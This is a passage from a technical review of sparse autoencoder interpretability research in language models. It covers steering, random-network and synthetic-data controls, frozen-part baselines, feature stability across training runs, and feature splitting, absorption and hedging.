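Features rarely had effects in one consistent direction. Among those selected on tasks that depend on the prompt, only three of 239 cases had one, counting each task and autoencoder separately. Of the 10,632 features with enough data that help the model recall which country a city is in, 25 had one. About a fifth of the country features had effects confined to a few directions, which was much less common among the features for prompt-based tasks.

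A feature can have a clear function even if its effect varies between prompts. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a word should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. No single list of promoted tokens describes that function, and steering with a fixed vector may not reproduce it.

### Whether more interpretable autoencoders steer better

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by scoring the features' automated labels. To measure steering, a language model gave each reply three grades from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these grades, which is zero if any grade is zero.

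Autoencoders with more interpretable features were only somewhat better for steering. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.298, which means that in about 65% of pairs of autoencoders, the one with the higher interpretability score also had the higher steering score, compared with 50% by chance. The association was strongest when about 50 features were active per token and disappeared at around 500 or more.

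Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, without considering what the features represented. This roughly doubled the average steering score on all three models. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, the score rose from 0.133 to 0.328, out of a maximum of 2. An autoencoder's gain from this selection had almost no correlation with its interpretability (−0.07). They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively. This conclusion is stronger than the result supports, because the correlation concerns improvement rather than how well the selected features steer, and an autoencoder that steered badly at first had more room for a large percentage gain.

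### What an ALL CAPS feature would have to do

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* adopts Timo Freiesleben's definition, under which a part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. For an ALL CAPS feature to meet this definition, it should fire on text in capitals, adding it should produce capitals or emphasis, and removing it should impair the model's handling of capitals.

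In the second test, researchers would add the feature while the model answers ordinary lower-case prompts. If the replies switch to capitals but keep their calm wording, the direction controls letter case. If they stay in lower case but gain exclamation marks and forceful language, the direction is closer to emphasis or loudness. Xie's best feature for capitals passed the letter-case version of this test on most prompts. A feature that fails might still be an input feature, like the one for "primary", especially if it comes from an early layer.

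To test removal, researchers could give the model a passage in capitals that breaks off mid-sentence, and compare its scores for the next word in capitals and in lower case. Removing the feature should shrink the preference for capitals while leaving the choice of word mostly unchanged, and removing other equally active features should not. If removing the feature has little effect, they could also remove the other capital-letter features in that layer, since any of them could be a backup. They could also ask the model whether the writer is shouting. If removing the feature makes the model continue in lower case but doesn't change its answer, "capital letters" describes the feature better than "loudness".

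## Controls with random networks and known answers

An autoencoder with tens of thousands of features can fit many kinds of data, and text has plenty of structure before any language model processes it. A feature that fires whenever the word "papers" appears could seem meaningful only because the word is common. To measure how much of a feature's apparent meaning comes from the language model, researchers can repeat the analysis on an untrained model. They can also keep the trained model and randomise part of the autoencoder, or replace the model's activations with artificial data whose true directions they know.

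### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared five versions of the open Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Version | How it differs from the trained model |
|---|---|
| Trained | No difference |
| Initial | Has the weights from before training began |
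| Fully randomised | Has random weights, with the same mean and variance as each trained table of weights |
| Randomised except embeddings | Has random weights, but keeps the trained tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into next-token scores |
| Noise control | Has the trained weights, but receives a new random vector every time a token appears |

In the random versions, a given token still starts with the same vector every time it appears. The noise control removes even that regularity, so there should be nothing to label.

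The team trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream, usually with 64 times as many features as the stream has dimensions and 32 active per token. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B labelled each feature, then used the label to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a passage activate it. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. Bricken and colleagues had likewise found in 2023 that label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

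Explained variance followed a similar pattern, with the random versions generally scoring closer to the trained model than to the noise control. A third common score measures how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations. This score means little for a random model because it predicts text very badly either way.

### Where trained models still differed

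The features themselves were less alike than their scores. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃ + …)

Each p is one token's share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. A feature that fires only on "papers" has an H of zero, and one that fires equally on many tokens has a high H. In trained models, the average H rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, the average H was generally lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers.

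The examples from the largest model show the same difference. In the random versions, the sampled features fired on single tokens such as "trainers", "papers", "small" and "tasks". The trained model had some features like these, but it also had one for prepositions in Spanish and Italian, one for numbers in European street addresses, and one for the first part of surnames such as "Dunham" and "Jolie". Label scores fell as H rose in the random models, and only the trained model had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their labels.

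Researchers discussing an early version of the study in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, blamed the scoring method. A feature that fires on one token is the easiest kind to label, because "fires on this token" is a complete description. An autoencoder can so get a high average score from features that reflect nothing the model has learned. One commenter quoted Anthropic's 2023 control, in which the random one-layer model also produced many single-token features, including ones for "span" and "file". Its other features fired on seemingly arbitrary subsets of contexts such as code, and the Anthropic team could not find interpretations that made much sense.

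Single-token features appear in random networks because multiplying by random weights doesn't destroy sparse structure. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where D is the table of directions and z is a list of strengths that are mostly zero. After a random table of weights W, the activation is

Wx = (WD)z

Only the directions have changed, so the strengths z are just as sparse as before. Token identity is sparse in this way, since only one of tens of thousands of possible tokens occupies each position. Heap and colleagues also passed ordinary word vectors through a small random network, including its nonlinear step, and found the outputs easier to reconstruct sparsely than the original vectors. Random networks may therefore add sparse structure as well as preserve it. The team did not determine which effect matters more in random transformers.

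A feature for "papers" in a random network thus reflects real information, but the network carries that information only because the token was in the input. The label scores can't distinguish information that passes through a model from information that the model has learned to compute.

### Recovering known directions

A more direct test is to build activations from known directions and check whether an autoencoder recovers them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. The autoencoders had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at once, which matched the data. They counted a direction as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

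In the more realistic version of the test, the most common direction appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in three in a million. The autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four architectures recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but BatchTopK and JumpReLU each recovered only three of the 3,200 while explaining 67% of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations reasonably well even when almost all of its directions are wrong.

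The 7 to 9% figure counts every direction equally, however rarely it appears. The autoencoders mainly recovered the most common directions, and in this test the most common 9% account for about 59% of all occurrences. An active direction picked at random would therefore be in the dictionary much more than 9% of the time. This doesn't help explain the result with equal frequencies, where no direction was more common than the others.

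Crowding also made the test difficult. When 20 directions are active in 100 dimensions, the others add noise of typical size √(20/100), or about 0.45, to the reading of any one direction, compared with a true strength of about 1. If an encoder projected each activation onto the 3,200 correct directions, dozens of inactive directions would give readings above 1, but only about half of the 20 active ones would. TopK's near-perfect score with equal frequencies shows that an autoencoder could still learn the directions. But it is hard to say how much the other designs' failures reveal about real language models, whose activations have thousands of dimensions.

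Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active at once. By the same calculation, the noise is about 0.21 times a typical strength. They also made the data more like language by having some directions tend to occur together and arranging many in trees, where a specific direction can be active only if a general one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They gave the autoencoders only 4,096 features because they assume that real dictionaries are always smaller than the number of features in the model.

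They matched each SAE feature to the most similar true direction and compared when the two were active. They scored each match by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of a feature's activations on which the true direction is also active). The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Probes trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974, so the activations contained the information, but the autoencoders failed to separate it cleanly. An F1 of 0.88 is a much better result than one would expect from the 7 to 9%, but the two figures measure different things. F1 here is an average over the features that the autoencoder has, whereas Korznikov and colleagues counted the true directions it missed.

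Good reconstruction was again a poor guide to recovery. The matching pursuit design picks its features one at a time, choosing each to explain what the previous ones left over. It had the highest explained variance in the benchmark but matched the true directions poorly. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the directions into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its recovery fell. Directions overlap more in fewer dimensions, which gives a flexible enough encoder more ways to build the same activation from the wrong ones.

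The two teams disagree about which architectures work best. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on the SynthSAEBench data. Matryoshka had the lowest recovery of the four, and TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test, had the highest. The teams used different training settings and measures of recovery, so a ranking from either one may not hold in other settings.

Artificial data of this kind is in one respect a best case for sparse autoencoders, because every feature is a direction, as the linear representation hypothesis assumes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore conclude that failures on this data come from the autoencoders. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated, so the recovery rates can't be used as estimates for a language model.

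### Autoencoders with random parts

For real activations, where nobody knows the true directions, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that could learn less. They trained most of them on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features, and used three kinds of restriction:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training, while the encoder learns when each feature should fire.
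- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The encoder again learns freely.
- A frozen encoder projects activations onto random directions that never change. Training sets only the thresholds for firing and the decoder.

If ordinary autoencoders score well because they have learned the model's own features, they should clearly outperform all three. The researchers compared them on automated labels, probing and causal editing. The label score was the accuracy of using a feature's label to tell 50 passages that activate the feature from 50 random ones. For probing, they picked the feature that best separated texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and measured how accurately it classified new texts. Guessing would score 0.5 on both the label and probing tests.

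The editing test, RAVEL, changes one fact about something and checks that other facts stay the same. For example, researchers train a method to select features, then copy the strengths of those features from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. The score averages the success rates for changing the intended fact and preserving the others.

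The best restricted version scored 0.87 on labels, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoder, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. These headline figures come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the ordinary autoencoder on everything. The averages for BatchTopK, with 160 features active per token, were:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
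|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder came closest on probing but did much worse on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. The frozen decoder in the table used some information from the data, because the researchers drew its random directions to have the same overall spread as real activations.

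Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the ordinary autoencoder did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each average covers only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference in the other 19 comparisons doesn't show that the versions are equally good. Still, the differences are small for a comparison between learned and partly random features. A researcher who saw only a probing score of 0.69 would have no reason to suspect that the decoder was random.

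### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. Its final direction can be

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random starting direction and u is a learned direction perpendicular to it. If u points almost exactly along one of the model's own directions, then d has a cosine of about 0.6 with that direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02, so the learned part can be about 30 times as large as a chance overlap.

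Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any soft-frozen direction could match a given feature exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a partial match might still be good enough for editing. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the learned part from 0.6 to about 0.31. The editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. This makes it harder to attribute the scores to learned directions, though 0.31 is still about 15 times a typical chance overlap.

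They chose this baseline partly because ordinary decoder directions stay close to their starting points early in training. After 5% of training, one autoencoder had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved. But the directions may keep improving after reconstruction levels off. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained autoencoders on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the decoder directions from separate training runs kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 epochs.

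In both decoder baselines, training can still shape when each feature fires, and labels and probing depend only on when features fire. A good score for a frozen decoder on these two tests therefore shows that a feature can be readable even when its decoder direction, which researchers would use for steering, is arbitrary, but it doesn't show that random features are as readable as learned ones.

Only the frozen encoder fixes what each feature responds to, and it did clearly worse on labels. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7, whereas the ordinary autoencoder averaged 0.90. Some of the frozen encoder's features were still readable, possibly because their random directions were applied to a trained model's activations. If the model has learned to give similar activations to texts about deadlines, a random direction that happens to respond strongly to one such text will tend to respond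 to the others. The meaning would then come from the language model, not the encoder. Applying a frozen encoder to a randomised language model would test this explanation.

### How much the tests can detect

Learned and random features could also tie because the test can't detect a difference between them. On layer 19 of Gemma, every autoencoder, including the ordinary one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to change the intended fact but preserve all the others. The tie on that layer therefore shows mainly that editing didn't work well with any of the autoencoders.

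Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured the noise in these tests by scoring one trained autoencoder five times with different random seeds, on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B that Korznikov and colleagues used most. A difference between two single scores is reliable only if it is at least 0.035 for single-feature probing, 0.016 for labels and 0.004 for editing. The 0.03 gap in labels is therefore large enough to detect in one run, but the 0.03 gap in probing is not. These thresholds cover only scoring noise. Retraining the autoencoder adds more, and the editing scores of Korznikov and colleagues varied by about 0.05 between runs.

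Chanin also used the SynthSAEBench data to check whether several tests give higher scores to autoencoders that recover known directions. Probing did so reasonably well, but its scores levelled off near the maximum too early. With 16 features per probe, nearly every autoencoder scored above 0.99 at detecting single directions that its dictionary was large enough to include, although the autoencoders' average cosine with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Another test measures how well researchers can remove a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession, by ablating features. On this test, an artificial autoencoder with perfect features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin couldn't check the label and editing tests this way because they need real text or a real language model.

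If a test can rank perfect features below imperfect ones, a poor or tied result on it is weak evidence against the features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and comparing their scores on each test.

### What a high score can establish

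Bayes' rule makes the consequence for a single feature precise. Suppose a researcher is unsure whether a feature reflects something that the language model has learned, and then sees its label score:

odds after = odds before × P(score if learned) / P(score if not learned)

If both kinds of feature are about equally likely to get that score, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. A high label score then can't show that a feature is the model's own, but the existence of high-scoring random features doesn't make this one any less likely to be real. The artificial data gives a separate reason for caution about dictionaries as a whole, because the autoencoders missed or blurred directions known to be in the data.

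Evidence is stronger when a random network would be unlikely to reproduce it. For example, Templeton and colleagues' feature for the Golden Gate Bridge fired on text in several languages and on pictures, which have no tokens in common. Ablation experiments that compare a feature with other equally active ones are also stronger evidence than a label score, because they measure an effect on the trained model's output. However, the comparison features usually come from the same trained autoencoder, so these experiments show that one feature matters more than another for a task, but not that an autoencoder with a frozen decoder would lack a feature that matters as much.

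The randomised Pythia models would be a useful comparison for features that respond to capital letters. A feature for the single token "TEXT" could easily appear in a fully randomised model, so we learn little from finding one in a trained model. A feature that fires on hundreds of different words in capitals would be harder to explain that way, because random embeddings for "DOG" and "CAT" have no more in common than those for "DOG" and "cat". If this feature appeared in a model where only the embeddings were trained, the model would have learned to mark capitals in its embeddings, and the feature wouldn't be evidence that later layers compute anything about capitals. A feature for shouting should depend on more than the token itself, so we would expect it to disappear in both random versions.

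## Whether different autoencoders find the same features

If SAE features are the language model's own variables, autoencoders with different starting weights, sizes or training texts should find the same features. Researchers can test this without labels or steering by training a second autoencoder and comparing the two dictionaries.

### The same data with a different starting point

An autoencoder's features come in no particular order, so feature 12 in one run need not correspond to feature 12 in another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings,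 with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. When they compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

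Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automated label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments of longer words. A single run can therefore miss an easily interpreted feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary usefully divides up the activations but is not a complete list of the features the model uses.

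Two later studies measured how often each feature reappears in other autoencoders. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three autoencoders for each setting on Pythia 70M. Both studies compared only decoder directions, again with a threshold of 0.7.

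| Study and language model | Features | Active per token | Test for a stable feature | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | 64 | Match in at least 95% of the other 95 runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues, Pythia 70M | 8,192 | 64 | Match in both other runs | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues, Pythia 70M | 8,192 | 128 | Match in both other runs | 56% |
| Lim and colleagues, Pythia 70M | 8,192 | 256 | Match in both other runs | 3% |

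In the last row, the number of active features is half the number of dimensions in the residual stream, and only 21% of the dictionary fired often enough to analyse. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap fell as the number of active features or the size of the dictionary increased. Overlap also depends on the type of autoencoder. On GPT-2, 81% of the features from a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty were stable, compared with 52% for a TopK autoencoder with about as many active features. But the ReLU autoencoder explained less of the variance (83%, compared with 89% for TopK).

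A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so two matched features could respond to different things. Lim and colleagues checked this by correlating how strongly the features fired. With 64 or 128 features active per token, the median correlation between matched features was 0.90. The median correlation with the second-closest feature in the other dictionary was at most 0.03. At these settings, most matched pairs are therefore the same feature, judged by both direction and firing pattern.

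Training on more data makes dictionaries more alike, even after reconstruction has mostly stopped improving. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. Training on 5 million tokens gave reconstruction close to the reference's, but only 2% of the features matched under a strict test. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, autoencoders converge on the same features as training data increases. One condition is that only one dictionary minimizes the loss, ignoring the order of its features. If two different dictionaries fit the activations equally well, more data won't make separate training runs learn the same one.

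### The features that do not come back

On GPT-2, more training made features more consistent across runs, but only at first. The share of features that reappeared in at most 5% of other runs fell early in training, then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

These unstable features contributed little to the reconstruction. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to compensate. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions. The automated labels for unstable features mentioned punctuation and capitalisation more often, and 39% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features. A feature for capital letters may therefore be less likely than most to reappear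 when an autoencoder is retrained.

The unstable features changed from run to run but stayed in the same part of the activation space. The main directions spanned by the unstable features in one run also described those in other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues think the autoencoder often finds the right region but divides it up differently each time. They reproduced this with 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe points in a plane. This shows that the mechanism can make features unstable, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

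They also repeated the training on a randomly initialised GPT-2. Automated labels could still score well, as Heap and colleagues had found with random Pythia models, but very few features were stable across runs. Agreement between runs is therefore better evidence than label scores that a feature comes from something the language model has learned.

### What a larger dictionary adds

A feature in a small dictionary may divide into several in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. Their feature for base64 text became three features in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a split by letter case in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, with one feature for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Splitting alone doesn't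 lose any information, since the two features together still cover the letter.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed a technique called stitching to measure what a larger dictionary adds. They take one feature from the larger autoencoder and add its contribution to the smaller one's reconstruction:

new reconstruction = small autoencoder's reconstruction + (strength of the added feature) × (its decoder direction)

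If the error falls, the feature adds information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If the error rises, the smaller autoencoder already captured that information, and the reconstruction now contains it twice. For example, if the smaller autoencoder correctly reconstructs a component with strength 1, adding a second copy raises its strength to 2.

Leask and colleagues applied this method to GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 or more features. Adding features whose closest counterpart in the smaller dictionary had a cosine below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, which showed that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Features above 0.7 tended to increase the error when added, but could replace their counterparts instead. By adding the first kind and swapping in the second, they went from 768 features to 12,288 in stages, with reconstruction improving on average at each one.

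Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features from the smaller ones at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square with "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a feature for every combination, which is sparser because each object needs only one active feature, but it then has no feature for "blue" alone.

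"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" looks for features that combine simpler ones by using a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another. With 2,304 units, it learned to rebuild the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, using about four units for each. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

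Leask and colleagues conclude that features in large dictionaries can often be divided further. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. A geometric decomposition also doesn't show how the language model uses a feature. The model could use the Einstein feature as a single variable whose direction happens to lie near those for related concepts.

### Absorption

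The "capital E" part of the Einstein feature resembles a finding from Chanin and colleagues' study of first letters, which make a good test because the right answer is always clear. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. They then trained a probe for each letter on the activations at that last word, and found the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to each probe's direction.

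In one layer-3 autoencoder, a feature appeared to detect words starting with "s", with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", even though a probe correctly classified the word's first letter and the model could spell it. A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the "s" feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the "starts with s" direction as the "s" feature would have.

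The model relied on that contribution. Of the features active on "short", removing the one for the word itself reduced the model's preference for the letter S by far the most. When the researchers first took the probe's direction out of that feature, removing what remained of the feature had no significant effect. They call it absorption when a specific feature takes over a general feature's contribution and the general feature stops firing.

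Training for sparsity favors absorption even when the dictionary has room for both features. Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors, where p is the direction for a general concept and c is the direction for a specific one. Suppose the specific concept never occurs without the general one, so the activation is either p or p + c. One dictionary has features along p and c. Another has features along p and the unit vector (p + c)/√2.

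| Activation | Strengths with separate features | Total | Strengths with absorption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| p + c | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, √2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations perfectly, but the L1 penalty is lower by 0.59λ with absorption whenever the specific concept is present. The simple encoder can produce the feature strengths that absorption requires. If the general feature's encoder direction is p − c, the projection onto it is 1 for p and 0 for p + c. If the specific feature's encoder direction is √2c, the projection is 0 for p and √2 for p + c.

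Training can reach this solution gradually. If the specific feature takes over a fraction δ of the general feature's contribution, the total strength for p + c is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

The total penalty is 2 with no absorption, 1.62 at δ = ½ and 1.41 at δ = 1. Because it falls throughout, it pushes gradient descent towards more absorption until the general feature is inactive. The proof by Chanin and colleagues allows the decoder direction to grow longer, so the total falls from 2 to 1. A TopK autoencoder has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of its k places for another feature, and the team found absorption there too.

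Suppose a language model has one direction for text in capitals and another for NASA, which is almost always in capitals. An autoencoder could learn an ALL CAPS feature that fires on "STOP" and "CHAPTER ONE" but not on "NASA", because the NASA feature also supplies the capitals direction. The list of top examples would not show this exception. A researcher who used "NASA" to test whether the ALL CAPS feature represents letter case or loudness would wrongly take its failure to fire as evidence for loudness. To avoid this mistake, they could also test made-up strings of capitals, which are unlikely to have features of their own, or check whether the NASA feature's decoder direction overlaps with a probe for capitals.

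Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in dictionaries with more features or with fewer features active at once. Their figures are probably too low, because they counted a case only if the general feature did not activate at all and a single other feature had by far the largest effect.

Making the dictionary smaller causes a different problem, in which one feature mixes two concepts. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traces this to the reconstruction error. Suppose there is room for only one feature, and the specific concept, c, is present in a fifth of the texts that contain the general concept, p. A feature along p has an error of 0 on p alone and 1 on p + c, for an average of 0.2. If the feature tilts towards c by 0.1 radians, the errors become 0.01 and 0.80, and the average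 falls to 0.17, so the best single feature is a mixture. In an experiment with these proportions, the feature contained about a quarter as much of c as of p.

Hedging can occur when concepts are merely correlated, but absorption requires one to imply the other, at least most of the time. To look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to trained autoencoders, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. The shift was much smaller in larger dictionaries but did not disappear even with 65,536 features. A researcher who shrinks a dictionary to reduce absorption will therefore get more hedging.

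### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a model could have a single true set of features even though autoencoders disagree. They start from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is a weighted sum of at most K directions, called atoms, from a large fixed set. The atoms must also be distinct enough that the weights can be recovered from the activation.

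If the texts combine the atoms in enough different ways, this description is unique in a strong sense. No exact dictionary can describe every activation with fewer than K features, and any exact dictionary with fewer features in total must use at least 2K of them for some activations. Peng and colleagues give the example of a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents one word for both. The word is efficient until they see a tree on its own and need a second word to cancel the sidewalk.

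Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom. The paper's central result, the recovery principle, is that a well-trained dictionary of m features will still contain the most common ones. It guarantees recovery of any atom i for which

pᵢ ≥ C × (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + pₘ₊₃ + …)

where p is the share of texts in which an atom is active, the atoms on the right are numbered from most to least common, and C is a constant. The sum covers every atom beyond the m most common. As m grows, it shrinks, and the guarantee extends to rarer atoms. Two runs can therefore disagree about rare features while both contain the common atoms.

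The theory makes three predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested on autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features:

1. Many features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. In dictionaries of 4,096, 72.6% of the features for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in all five larger sizes.
2. Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Across five collections of text, pairs of dictionaries shared 26 to 59% of their features. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, gave a median overlap of 1% and a maximum of 15%.
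3. A large enough dictionary should contain both general and specific features. The researchers looked for single features that detect first letters and two-letter prefixes, the countries and continents of cities, and groups of species from kingdom to genus. At every level, average F1 was highest at one of the two largest sizes.

Under the third prediction, a general feature lost to splitting or absorption should eventually return. For one of the models, the best feature for words starting with "a" did return. The table gives the share of words with each prefix on which that feature fired.

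| Dictionary size | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a dictionary size of 2,048, separate features for "ab-", "ap-" and "as-" had taken over most of those words. At 131,072, the dictionary had both these specific features and a general one that fired on nearly everything. Peng and colleagues describe the features in the smaller dictionaries as molecules, or mixtures of atoms that separate when the dictionary is large enough. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest one, so they think splitting may result mainly from too few active features.

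Both models in these tests, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, are embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for comparison with other texts. That vector is the model's final output, so no later layer computes with it. The results are evidence that such vectors have a stable structure, but they can't show which variables a language model uses while it predicts the next token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

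### How far the theory fits the earlier results

The theory can explain why larger dictionaries agree less from one seed to another. When Peng and colleagues retrained three of their own autoencoders with new seeds, the share of matching features fell with size while the number rose:

| Dictionary size | Matching features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 92% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54% |

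The overlap can therefore be low even as the number of features that every run finds grows. Common features were also the most likely to persist, which fits the GPT-2 finding that unstable features fire less often. But the recovery principle does not predict how large the overlap should be. If the r-th most common atom is active in proportion to 1/r², a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed to recover only about ten times as many atoms. The 70% in the first test is an experimental result, well beyond what the proof guarantees.

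Absorption is harder to reconcile, because the calculation above favours it even when there is room for both features. Peng and colleagues avoid it with two assumptions. The first is that the number of active features is limited to the true number of atoms, with no penalty on their total strength, so using fewer features has no benefit. The second is that the specific atom can be stronger than the general one. In the earlier calculation both always had strength 1, so one feature could represent both, but a single feature can't do this when the strengths vary separately. Chanin and colleagues saw a partial version of this in artificial data. When the general concept's strength varied, its feature often fired weakly alongside the specific one instead of turning off.

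These assumptions also make the theory hard to refute. Whenever a general feature has gaps, a supporter can reply that the dictionary was too small or had the wrong number of active features. Peng and colleagues make this argument about Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, inferring from its clusters of similar directions that too few features are active at once. But allowing more doesn't always help. On GPT-2, raising the number from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable features from 5% to 12%. To test the theory, researchers need a way to find the right number that doesn't depend on whether the resulting features look atomic.

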